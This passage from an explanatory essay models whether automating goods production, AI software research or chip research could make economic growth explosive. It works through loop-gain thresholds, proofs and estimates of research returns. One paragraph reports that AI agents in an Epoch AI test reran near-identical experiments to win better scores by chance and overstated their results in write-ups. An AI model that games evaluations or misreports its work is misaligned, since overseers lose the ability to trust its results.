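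This argument does not necessarily change the condition r > 1. In the one-technology model, research capital already grows in proportion to output, and the information from economic activity might do the same. The argument affects the surge more, because a company can move computers into research within months but can't make the rest of the economy produce a hundred times as much information. Tasks within research that still need people could hold back the surge in a similar way.

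### Limits on parallel research

Bloom and colleagues' method estimates r, the ratio of λ to β, but not the size of either. An r of 2 could come from a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.3, or from 0.06 and 0.03. Both pairs are over the threshold, but if technology initially grows at 2% a year, the one-variable formula gives an explosion after about 170 years for the first pair and about 1,700 years for the second.

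Some growth theorists go further and treat both parameters as effectively zero. Ideas do not get harder to find, but beyond some point extra researchers don't find them any faster, as in Trammell's example of the robot factory. The growth rate of technology is then

g_A = f(E)

where f rises with research effort E but never passes a fixed ceiling. This would explain why so many more researchers have not raised the growth rate: research was already close to the ceiling. Automation would add more effort of a kind that had stopped helping, so growth might rise slightly and would then stay constant.

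This account and the semi-endogenous one both fit steady growth in the economy as a whole, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the effect of a hundredfold increase in research. The efficiency of chips doubled roughly every 18 months for decades, which is a reason to doubt that a ceiling near 2% applies to research in general. Each field could still have its own ceiling, and it might be far lower in medicine or construction than in chips.

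Better technology might also raise the ceiling, for instance if faster computers shorten each experiment. Trammell and Korinek then write the growth rate as h(A)·f(K), where h(A) is the effect of technology on the ceiling. Once research capital is plentiful, growth is explosive if h rises like any positive power of A, however small, but the growth rate levels off if h does. Trammell and Korinek think one can only speculate today about the shape of h.

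### Shorter-lived profits

Firms might also choose not to do the research that would make growth explode. An innovator earns extra profits only until someone else develops something better (economists call this creative destruction), so each innovation is worth less to the firm that develops it when innovations arrive faster.

Suppose an innovation earns $10 million a year until a better one replaces it, and the interest rate is 5%. If replacement takes ten years on average, the innovation is worth about $67 million when it is introduced. The value falls to $9.5 million if replacement takes one year, and to about $0.8 million if it takes a month. If an innovation costs $20 million to develop, investors stop funding faster research once the average time to replacement falls to about two years and three months.

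Aghion and colleagues build a model in which this effect can make automation slow growth. Each innovation requires two steps, and machines take over only the first. As the machines get faster, the reward for human work on the second step shrinks because the next innovation will arrive sooner. In the limit where innovations follow one another without delay, the private return to human research falls to zero and innovation stops.

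The result depends on a second step that stays expensive. If AI reduced the whole cost of an innovation from $20 million to $200,000, investors in the example would still make money even if each innovation were replaced about every week. However, Trammell and Korinek point out that many models of creative destruction already treat capital as the only input to research. These models don't predict explosive growth, because each innovation has to last long enough to repay its cost. This limit comes from the way the market rewards innovation, unlike a ceiling on parallel research, so a government that wanted faster growth could pay for the research itself.

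## Automating goods and research together in a one-sector model

When machines do the research but people still limit the output of goods, a 1% improvement in technology lets the economy build only 1% more research machines. If machines also take on more of the work of making goods, the same improvement lets it build more than 1% more, because the extra machines raise output too. Aghion and colleagues combined both kinds of automation in one model and found that growth can explode even if people still do some of the work in both research and goods production.

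### Two multipliers in one loop

The model gives technology its own exponent in goods production, τ:

Y = A^τ · K^α · L^(1−α)

change in A = A^(1−β) · K^ξ · S^(λ−ξ)

S is the number of human researchers. The capital exponent in research, ξ, is the percentage by which the flow of ideas rises when capital rises by 1%. The numbers of workers and researchers are constant, and a constant share of output becomes new capital. As in Zeira's model, α and ξ rise when machines take over tasks. The whole capital stock appears in both equations, but dividing it between goods and research in fixed proportions would change only the constants.

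Suppose capital rises by 1%. The flow of ideas rises by ξ%, and technology pulls ahead of its old path until it is ξ/β% higher, when the greater difficulty of finding ideas cancels the benefit of the extra capital. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by τ% directly, and by τ/(1−α)% once the additional output has paid for additional capital. One trip around the loop therefore turns 1% more capital into γ% more, where

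γ = [τ/(1−α)] · [ξ/β]

This product is the loop gain. Below 1, each round adds less than the last and the process fades. Above 1, each round adds more, and growth is explosive. The threshold condition γ > 1 is the same as

τ·ξ > (1−α)·β

The condition for automating research alone, r > 1, is the special case in which technology makes only workers more productive, so τ = 1−α, and machines do all the research, so ξ = λ.

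Aghion and colleagues work through a case in which α, ξ and β are all one half. The loop gain is then 2τ, so growth explodes if τ is above one half, even though people still do half the tasks in both goods and research. At τ = 1, 1% more capital leads to 1% better technology and then to 2% more capital. At τ = 0.4, 1% more capital leads to a further 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on, with the total increase approaching 5%. But a β of one half is much lower than the estimates for the whole economy imply, and the result requires Cobb-Douglas production. If tasks are gross complements, machines have to do all of them for growth to explode.

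### A wrong proof and a short one

There is a quick way to see why the condition should be right. Trammell and Korinek set τ to 1 and assume that capital stays proportional to output, which makes K proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the law for technology gives

g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

The exponent is positive exactly when the threshold condition holds. As in the case where only research is automated, this argument isn't a proof, because capital grows more slowly than output in an explosion.

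Aghion and colleagues attempted a proof in a 2019 chapter. They multiplied the growth rates of capital and technology together and argued that technology's growth rate must eventually exceed A^((γ−1)/2), but the last step of the algebra doesn't follow from the one before it. Philip Trammell noticed the error and supplied a correct proof when he reviewed the chapter for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. His review, *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* (2023), mentions several other mistakes, but none that overturns the chapter's main conclusions.

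Jones was relieved that the correct proof wasn't trivial, but he suspected there was a cleaner one and used the question to test AI models. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found the cleaner proof on 13 December 2025.

The two equations are awkward because the change in each variable depends on its own level as well as on the other variable. ChatGPT's proof removes this problem by working with k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β instead of K and A. Leaving out wear and constants, the equations become

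change in k = a^n, with n = τ/β

change in a = k^m, with m = ξ/(1−α)

Multiplying m by n gives γ. The next step is to eliminate k. ChatGPT differentiates the equation for a again and integrates the result, but one can get to the same place by dividing one equation by the other. Either way, k^(m+1) ends up rising in proportion to a^(n+1). So once a is large enough, there is some positive constant C for which

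change in a ≥ C · a^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

This is the one-variable equation with η in place of p, except that a may grow even faster. If η > 1, a reaches infinity at a finite date. This condition is equivalent to m·n + m > m + 1, or γ > 1. Technology and capital become infinite at the same date.

Wear reduces k at a rate proportional to k. On the explosive path, investment rises in proportion to a^n and k in proportion to a^((n+1)/(m+1)). When γ is above 1, n is the larger exponent, so investment eventually far exceeds wear, though ChatGPT only sketches this part of the argument. Wear can't stop the process at the beginning either. Ideas do not wear out in this model, so technology keeps improving as long as there is any capital, and investment eventually exceeds wear.

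### How much automation is enough

For the US economy as a whole, r is about 0.32, so β is about 3.1 if λ is 1. If labour's share of income is 0.6, α is 0.4 and (1−α)·β is 1.86. A rough value for ξ, the capital exponent in research, is 0.1, which means that people do about nine tenths of the work. If τ is 1, τ·ξ is also 0.1. The loop gain is then about 0.05, far below the threshold.

Now let AI take over the same fraction f of people's remaining tasks in goods and in research. Capital's exponent in research rises to 0.1 + 0.9f, and labour's exponent in goods falls to 0.6(1−f). Growth is explosive if

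0.1 + 0.9f > 1.86(1−f)

which gives f > 1.76/2.76, or about 64%.

Below the threshold, if population grows at rate n, technology grows at r·n/(1−γ), and output per person grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. The last column of the table uses these formulas.

| Automated share f, in both goods and research | τ·ξ | (1−α)·β | Loop gain γ | Long-run growth of output per person, if n = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
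| 0% | 0.10 | 1.86 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 1.40 | 0.23 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 2.6% |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 9.6% |
| 64% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1.01 | Explosive |
| 75% | 0.78 | 0.47 | 1.67 | Explosive |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | Infinite | Explosive |

Automating the first quarter of tasks makes little difference to long-run growth, while raising the automated share from 50% to 60% nearly quadruples it. An economy could therefore automate much of its work with little sign that explosive growth was approaching.

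The shares of tasks automated in goods and research need not be equal for growth to become explosive. If AI does all the research, it has to take over only 46% of labour's tasks in goods. That share rises to 70% if AI does half of people's tasks in research, and to 95% if research stays as it is now. With these numbers, automating research alone is not enough, because even complete automation brings the loop gain only to 0.54.

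The 64% figure is sensitive to how quickly ideas get harder to find. Halving r to 0.16 raises it to 78%. Raising r to 0.6, roughly the value after correcting for the falling average ability of researchers, lowers it to 47%. The percentages also weight tasks by their share of wages, so automating 64% of tasks by this measure is not the same as automating 64% of jobs.

### When machines make all the goods

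If machines do all of labour's tasks in goods production, α is 1 and the right side of the threshold condition is zero. Any positive ξ then makes growth explosive, no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find.

When α = 1, capital can grow exponentially even if technology stands still. Ignoring depreciation, its growth rate is proportional to A^τ. If capital also does some of the research, its exponential growth keeps technology growing exponentially, and better technology makes capital grow faster. The economy approaches a path on which technology grows ξ/(β+τ) times as fast as capital. Technology's growth rate is then also proportional to A^τ, so technology follows the one-variable equation with p = 1 + τ.

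If people do all the research (ξ = 0), a constant number of researchers still improves technology, though ever more slowly. Growth then accelerates without limit but never becomes infinite at a finite date. If capital plays even a small role in research, growth does become infinite at a finite date.

Fully automating both goods and research therefore always makes growth explosive in this model. Trammell complains that this "could have been the paper's headline result" but that the chapter never quite states it.

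If ξ is small, output may reach physical limits long before growth looks explosive, even though the model predicts an explosion. Suppose capital grows by 20% a year at first, β is 3.1 and τ is 1. With ξ at 0.1, technology initially improves by about 0.5% a year on the path described above, and the explosion is 200 years away. Output would reach the rough energy limit of ten thousand times its present level after 40 years, when it would be growing at about 25% a year. With ξ at 1, the explosion would be only about 20 years away, and growth would pass 100% a year before output reached the same limit.

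### Increasing returns and early population growth

Davidson and Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar threshold by asking whether the inputs that an economy can accumulate have increasing returns. Suppose machines do all the research, and the economy permanently has 1% more capital and devotes 1% more to research. The capital raises output by α%. The research eventually raises technology by r%, and output by another r% if τ is 1. Output rises by more than the inputs did if

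α + r > 1

This is the threshold condition of Aghion and colleagues with ξ equal to λ. With r at 0.32, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that growth explodes if α exceeds 0.68. In the worked example, α reaches 0.68 when AI does all the research and 46% of labour's tasks in goods production.

They think full automation would normally put α close to 1, because factories can be copied along with the machines that run them. This leaves a wide margin, so growth would still explode even if the copies had substantial diminishing returns. A fixed input such as land, with a 5% share of income, would use up only a small part of that margin.

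The argument also gives an explanation for the acceleration of growth before the industrial revolution. Trammell and Korinek point out that the same equations describe a world in which people do all the work but their number grows in proportion to output. If land has an income share of q, population eventually rises in proportion to A^(1/q), and with people doing the research,

g_A ∝ A^(λ/q − β)

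Technology and population then grow explosively if r is greater than q. Michael Kremer used this kind of model in 1993 to explain why population growth sped up over a million years. Labour had the same role in his model that automated capital would have after AI.

After the demographic transition broke the link between output and population, capital was the only physical input that still grew with output. On the figures above, capital's loop gain is about 0.05, so growth should have stopped accelerating, as it did. Davidson argues that AI systems would replace the broken link between output and population.

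The parallel is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular threshold. The estimate of r comes from the modern United States, and nobody has measured it for early farmers. If land took 30% of income in a farming society, an r of 0.32 would be barely enough for an explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu add that semi-endogenous models also fit the twentieth century, when world growth stopped rising as population growth slowed in middle- and high-income countries. But they give some weight to explanations based on institutions, which would make them less confident that a larger workforce, human or artificial, is enough to accelerate growth.

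### Disputes about the threshold

The threshold depends on the semi-endogenous law for technology. Many growth theorists prefer another explanation for why growth has not sped up as the number of researchers has risen. In second-wave endogenous models, a larger population develops a wider range of products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same and each product improves at a constant rate.

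Evidence that research on individual products has become less productive doesn't rule this out, because firms may replace products that have become hard to improve with new ones. But Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, finds that almost all of these models have the strange implication that an economy could have produced infinite output in an arbitrarily short time without any AI. If a fixed number of researchers can improve a product exponentially, moving all researchers onto a shrinking range of products would make the remaining products improve faster and faster.

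Trammell sees two possible responses. One is that each product has its own ceiling on parallel research. Full automation then gives double-exponential growth at most, and no value of α or ξ makes growth explosive. The other is that economies have always wasted most of their research by spreading it over too many products. Automated researchers could then cause an explosion just by coordinating better, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell considers this much less plausible. His best guess is that increasing difficulty explains most but not all of the fall in research productivity, which favours the law used here.

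The model also assumes that β is constant. If the stock of technologies to discover is finite, β must eventually rise without limit. Machines could still build machines, but technology would stop improving, so growth would be exponential at best. Growth could still accelerate for a long time before then.

Seth Benzell, another economist who reviewed the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, objects to the assumption of a constant saving rate. In some of his models, young people save out of their wages and old people spend. Automation moves income from the young to the old, which reduces investment and can even reduce output.

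A lower saving rate would delay an explosion but would not change the threshold, since the saving rate doesn't appear in γ. Preventing the explosion would require the saving rate to keep falling as the economy grew. With full automation, λ = 1 and β = 3.1, it would have to lose at least 16% of its value with each doubling of output. From 25%, it would drop to 21% after one doubling and to less than 5% after ten. Trammell and Korinek doubt that people would reduce their saving this way. They show that in a fully automated economy with steadily improving technology, savers with standard preferences would not reduce saving fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. They also cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income currently save more than people who live on wages, which is the opposite of what Benzell's mechanism requires.

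Building capital takes time. If the capital stock could never grow by more than 30% a year, technology in the fully automated economy would eventually grow by about 10% a year and output by about 40%. This growth would be extraordinarily fast, but it would be exponential and would not keep accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that such delays would prevent growth of 30% a year only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the rest of the economy grew. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a peak of about 15%, so they do not think twice that peak is out of reach for an economy in which AI also helps build capital.

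Growth may also depend on some input that nobody has yet recognised as a limit, just as population went unrecognised for most of history. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, growth sped up about thirtyfold between the beginning of agriculture and the point when population growth became such a limit. Applying a simple statistical rule to this one case gives a 40% chance that another limit appears before growth speeds up tenfold again. They put the chance well below 40%, mainly because estimates of the combined returns to labour and capital are far above 0.68. They acknowledge that estimates from today's economies may be of little use for judging an economy that has run short of something else.

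## Automating AI software research alone, or chip research alone

Across the economy as a whole, ideas get harder to find so quickly that machines would have to take over most human work before growth became explosive. But AI runs on software and computer chips, which have improved much faster than technology overall. Between 2012 and 2023, for example, the computing power needed to train a language model of a given ability roughly halved every eight months. Better software and chips also make it possible to run more AI researchers, even if the rest of the economy hasn't grown.

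### The condition for software

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods, training data and the programs that let a model use tools. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality.

Suppose AI does a fraction fS of the tasks in software research, and a constant number of people do the rest. If the tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, research effort rises in proportion to S^fS. The law for technology then gives software the growth rate

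g_S ∝ (S^fS)^λ / S^β = S^(fS·λ − β)

Growth is explosive if the exponent is positive, which means

fS·rS > 1

where rS is the returns to software research, λ/β. When machines did research on technology in general, the loop ran through output, which had to pay for more machines. Software needs no such investment, because better programs can run on the chips that already exist.

If λ = 1 and rS = 1.5, each doubling of software requires 1.59 times as much research as the last. If AI does all the research, each doubling of software also doubles research effort, so the next doubling takes only 79% as long. If the first doubling takes six months, software becomes infinite after about 29 months. If people still do half the tasks, research effort rises by only 41% with each doubling of software. Each doubling then takes 12% longer than the last, and the growth rate falls toward zero.

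A loop below the threshold can still produce a large surge. Eth and Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which AI has just taken over all software research, rS is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months.

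### Estimates of the returns to software research

The simplest way to estimate rS is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show that this works well if both have grown steadily but can mislead if λ is small. They therefore also fit models in which progress varies randomly and sometimes jumps. The chess program Stockfish, one of their main examples, improved through frequent small updates between 2013 and 2024 but made a large jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks.

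The table gives each of their central estimates and the share of research that AI would have to do for an explosion if that estimate were right.

| Field | Central estimate of rS | Automated share needed, fS |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | More than 100%, so impossible |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 | 91% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | 63% |
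| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 29% |

Apart from the last, these estimates suggest an rS of about 1 or somewhat more. Estimates for image recognition alone range from 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with both outcomes.

It is often unclear whose research to count. For chess, one could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone who writes game-playing programs. The smaller group usually grows faster in a young field, so counting only that group lowers the estimated returns. Erdil and colleagues also report that often no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

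Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeat the exercise for language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates are above 1 for image recognition and reinforcement learning, and higher still for language models, but all three are very uncertain. Counting papers in one field also misses ideas borrowed from others. For instance, language models use a design feature called residual connections, which came largely from image recognition.

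To avoid counting papers, Ho and Whitfill also look at OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled. In continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third,

rS ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

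This puts rS just below the threshold. The true value may be higher, because OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, whose research staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. The calculation assumes that software improved at a constant rate, since nobody has good data on how the rate changed.

Eth and Davidson get higher values by adding gains that these estimates leave out. Developers also improve models after the main training, for example by giving them better tools, and these gains multiply the gains from better training. Eth and Davidson think this could as much as double rS. They allow for another doubling because new software also lets AI do things it couldn't do before, which efficiency estimates mostly miss. This gives a range of 1 to 4. Much of it lies above the threshold because of these two adjustments, which are informed guesses.

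### Whether experiments would run short of computing power

All these estimates come from periods when researchers had more and more chips. Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run AI systems, so if the number of chips stopped growing, software research might slow down no matter how many AI researchers there were.

Suppose computing power for experiments has an exponent of two thirds in research effort, as in the calculation for OpenAI, and researchers have an exponent of one third. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips for experiments then raises research effort by only 26%. Even if AI did all the researchers' work, fS could not exceed one third, so an explosion would require rS to be above 3. Ho and Whitfill conclude that all their estimates then fall below the threshold.

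If researchers and experiments are gross complements, adding AI researchers alone cannot sustain explosive software progress. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, slightly below the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. If the two inputs start with equal weight and experiments stay fixed, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers can raise research effort at most 2^5 = 32 times. Software progress would be very fast for a while, but once research effort neared this ceiling, it would slow as new ideas became harder to find.

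Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the shortage. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could also design better experiments, catch errors before running them and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. And small experiments can sometimes replace large ones: OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Eth and Davidson still lower their estimate of rS to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden later ran a simulation with fixed chips in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, using a central value of 1.2 for rS and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

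Training time could also slow the loop. The largest training runs take months, and AI researchers cannot benefit from a better model until it is ready. But developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing power. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it.

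### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experiments. Their model assumes that AI does all the researchers' work and that the stock of chips is fixed. The condition for explosive growth in software then depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power.

| Elasticity σ | Condition for explosive software growth |
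|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × researchers' exponent > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible because, if ideas got easier to find, software growth could explode even with a constant number of human researchers. An elasticity below 1 would therefore nearly rule out an explosion from software alone.

They infer σ from how AI companies divide their research budgets. If K is the computing power used for research, L the number of researchers, w their wage and p the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will choose

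ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/p)

σ measures how much more computing power companies buy per researcher when it becomes cheaper relative to wages. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from as early as 2014 to 2024, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.68 after allowing for poor data. This means that researchers can easily replace computing power.

Their other specification measures computing power by the number of experiments that a company can run at the scale of its largest models. If T is the computing power used to train a model of that size, the number of experiments is N = K/T, and each costs p·T. The equation becomes

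ln(N/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/(p·T))

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.30. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but zero is well within the margin of error. If σ were zero, adding researchers wouldn't help without more experiments.

The same history can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models and the computing power per researcher both grow 400-fold. If we count raw computing power, companies respond to a tenfold fall in price by buying 400 times as much per researcher, which implies a σ of 2.6. If we count frontier experiments, each one becomes 40 times more expensive relative to wages, but companies still run as many per researcher as before, which implies a σ of zero.

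Whitfill and Wu lean towards the version with frontier experiments. They argue that if raw computing power were the right measure, controlling for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate. But they had no direct data on how much computing power most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always the same multiple of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so the low estimate could be badly wrong. They treat the results as evidence that computing power could be a serious limit, but not as a reason to change one's views much.

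Researchers disagree about whether small experiments remain informative as models improve. If they do, better software reduces the compute that research needs, and the loop can continue on a fixed stock of chips. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, the savings cancel out, because the same software improvements also make the largest models more powerful. Learning from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest models would help a lot at first, but it wouldn't change the threshold unless that fraction kept shrinking.

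Computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without a shortage of either input halting progress. This is some evidence that research labor and raw computing power are not very strong complements. It is weaker evidence about frontier experiments, which became more expensive over the same period.

### How much of this research AI can do

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a direct test by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI asked two AI agents to invent a way of improving a language model after its main training. The benchmark was a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper describing this method or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments.

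OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments to get better scores by chance, and overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better but still failed to match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

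This test covered one invention on a limited budget, and an AI that fails to complete a whole project may still do many of its tasks. Other tests show rapid improvement. *ImportAI 449* describes a test from early 2026 in which the best agent scored 23.2% at improving small language models, up from 9.9% for an agent the previous September. Human teams scored 51.1%. In July 2026, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* described a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Fable introduced new ideas, whereas earlier models had mostly adjusted settings.

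AI companies report much greater automation in their own work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic says its Claude models can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Anthropic also said in June 2026 that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help.

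In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. One of METR's main conclusions, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that it observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

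A speed-up of this size shows that AI is already doing useful research, but not whether fS·rS is above 1. Progress also speeds up when AI takes over more tasks or companies buy more chips. The threshold determines whether progress would keep accelerating after both had stopped.

### The condition for chips

Chip research can feed back on itself in a similar way. Let H be the level of chip technology, measured by the computing power that a dollar buys. If spending on chips and the quality of AI software stay constant, the number of AI researchers eventually rises in proportion to H. When AI does a fraction fH of chip research, research effort rises in proportion to H^fH, and

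g_H ∝ H^(fH·λ − β)

with λ and β now describing chip research. Growth is explosive if

fH·rH > 1

A new chip design doesn't help research until factories have made the chips and companies have installed them. Like slow investment in research machines, this lag delays the explosion but doesn't change the threshold.

The usual estimate of rH comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining this pace took 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research effort grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an rH of about 5. At that value, each doubling requires 15% more research effort than the last. For the economy as a whole, with returns of 0.32, each doubling requires nearly nine times as much effort as the last. AI would need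 to do one fifth of chip research for growth in chip technology to become explosive.

Transistor counts only approximate the computing power that a dollar buys. Davidson had earlier estimated rH directly from prices and got about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, between 2006 and 2022. Eth and Davidson caution that these figures may be somewhat too high. Chip designers also benefited from better laboratory equipment and from research in other fields, which a count of the industry's researchers can miss.

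The 20% threshold is a share of all inputs to chip research, including equipment. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, so AI would have to take over a third of the thinking to reach the threshold. If AI took over all of the thinking but none of the other inputs, fH·rH would be 3.

Forethought doubles this to 6 because more computing power also lets developers train more capable models. It then lowers the figure to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and lowers it again because experts think current chip designs are approaching physical limits. These adjustments are rough, but the chip estimate starts so far above 1 that it would take a much larger error to bring it below 1 than it would for the software estimate.

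### Designing chips and building them

Companies can design better chips with computers alone, but making more of them takes factories, machines and people who can handle physical objects. Forethought therefore treats chip production as a separate loop, in which AI and robots build the factories that make the chips. It gives probabilities for each loop on the assumption that AI has already taken over all the human work in it, and does not account for regulation or deliberate attempts to slow progress.

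| Loop | Forethought's view of returns | Probability that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, perhaps slightly higher | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Very likely above 1 | About 80% |

These are judgements from a rough research note, not frequencies calculated from data. They also assume that AI will be able to do all the work, which is especially uncertain for chip production.

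Chip production gets the highest probability because it depends least on finding new ideas. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, output grows exponentially, as with the machines that built machines in the model of goods production. For growth to be faster than exponential, the robots must also improve robot technology. Forethought thinks this is likely, and expects innovation to compensate for scarce raw materials, as it has in the past.

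The loops can also strengthen one another, so several together may accelerate progress even if none could alone.

### How far the loops could go

Neither rS nor rH can stay above 1 forever. A fixed stock of chips can do only a limited amount of useful work, and once software reaches that limit, more software research would achieve nothing. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the limit to be just above human ability. They also expect that training the first AI able to replace human AI researchers will take far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

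Chips may have less room to improve, at least with current designs. If rH fell from 5 to 2, AI would have to do half of chip research, instead of one fifth, to reach the threshold. If rH fell below 1, even complete automation would not be enough.

Like the energy limit on output, a limit on software would matter mainly near the end of an explosive path. In the earlier example with an rS of 1.5, software improves a thousandfold in about 26 months and would become infinite after 29. If software could improve only a thousandfold, progress would stop three months before the predicted explosion. In practice, rS would probably start falling before then, slowing progress.

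### Why output might not move

Explosive growth in software or chips does not by itself make output grow explosively. Suppose AI does all software and chip research, but no tasks in goods production and no research on other technologies. Then neither S nor H appears in the production function, Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α). Both can become infinite in the model without changing output, because the additional AI workers only improve software and chips and do not grow food, build houses or develop better medicines.

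If AI does a fraction fY of labour's tasks in goods production, the supply of AI labour enters the production function with an exponent of fY·(1−α). In a Cobb-Douglas model, output then becomes infinite if AI labour does, however small fY is. But physical limits on software and chips keep AI labour finite, so the size of the exponent matters. The table shows the effect of a further millionfold increase in AI labour if labour's share of income is 0.6 and nothing else changes.

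| Share of labour's tasks in goods that AI does | Output after a millionfold increase in AI labour |
|---|---|
| 0% | Unchanged |
| 1% | 1.09 times as high |
| 10% | 2.3 times as high |
| 50% | 63 times as high |

If AI did 1% of these tasks, an enormous improvement in software and chips would raise output about as much as a few good years of ordinary growth. The effect would be even smaller if tasks were gross complements.

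Using AI for a small part of general research wouldn't help much either. If AI did 10% of general research, the same millionfold increase would raise technology only about 1.6-fold in the long run, given economy-wide returns of 0.32.

These calculations hold the automated shares constant, which is probably their least realistic assumption. Better software provides more copies of the same AI researcher, but it can also produce AI that does tasks earlier systems could not, which would raise fY and the automated share of general research. The effect of a software explosion on output therefore depends largely on how many tasks outside AI research the new systems could take over, including tasks that require robots.

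## How the threshold is derived when several technologies feed one another

The conditions for software and for chips each hold the other technology fixed. But better chips can run more AI software researchers, better software makes AI chip designers more productive, and progress in either can help research in the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues include these links in an innovation network, a semi-endogenous growth model in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. The threshold condition then applies to the whole network, and growth can become explosive even if no technology in it would grow explosively on its own.

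### Two technologies

Take two technologies, A1 and A2, each with a fixed number of researchers. Leaving out constants, their growth rates are

g1 = A2^ω12 / A1^β1

g2 = A1^ω21 / A2^β2

β1 and β2 are the difficulty parameters. The spillover ω12 is the percentage by which the growth rate of technology 1 rises when technology 2 improves by 1%, and ω21 measures the effect in the other direction.

If technology 2 improves by 1%, technology 1 eventually rises by ω12/β1%, just as it rose by ξ/β% after a 1% rise in capital in the one-sector model. Each 1% gained by technology 1 then raises technology 2 by ω21/β2%. The improvement comes back larger than it started if the product of these two effects is above 1, which means

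ω12 · ω21 > β1 · β2

Growth explodes if the product of the spillovers exceeds the product of the difficulty parameters. For example, suppose the difficulty parameter is 1 for technology 1 and 0.2 for technology 2, and both spillovers are 0.5. Alone, each technology would follow the one-variable equation with p below 1 (0 for technology 1 and 0.8 for technology 2), so its growth would fade. Together, their growth explodes because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is more than 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. A 1% improvement in technology 2 leads to a 0.5% improvement in technology 1, which leads to a further 1.25% improvement in technology 2.

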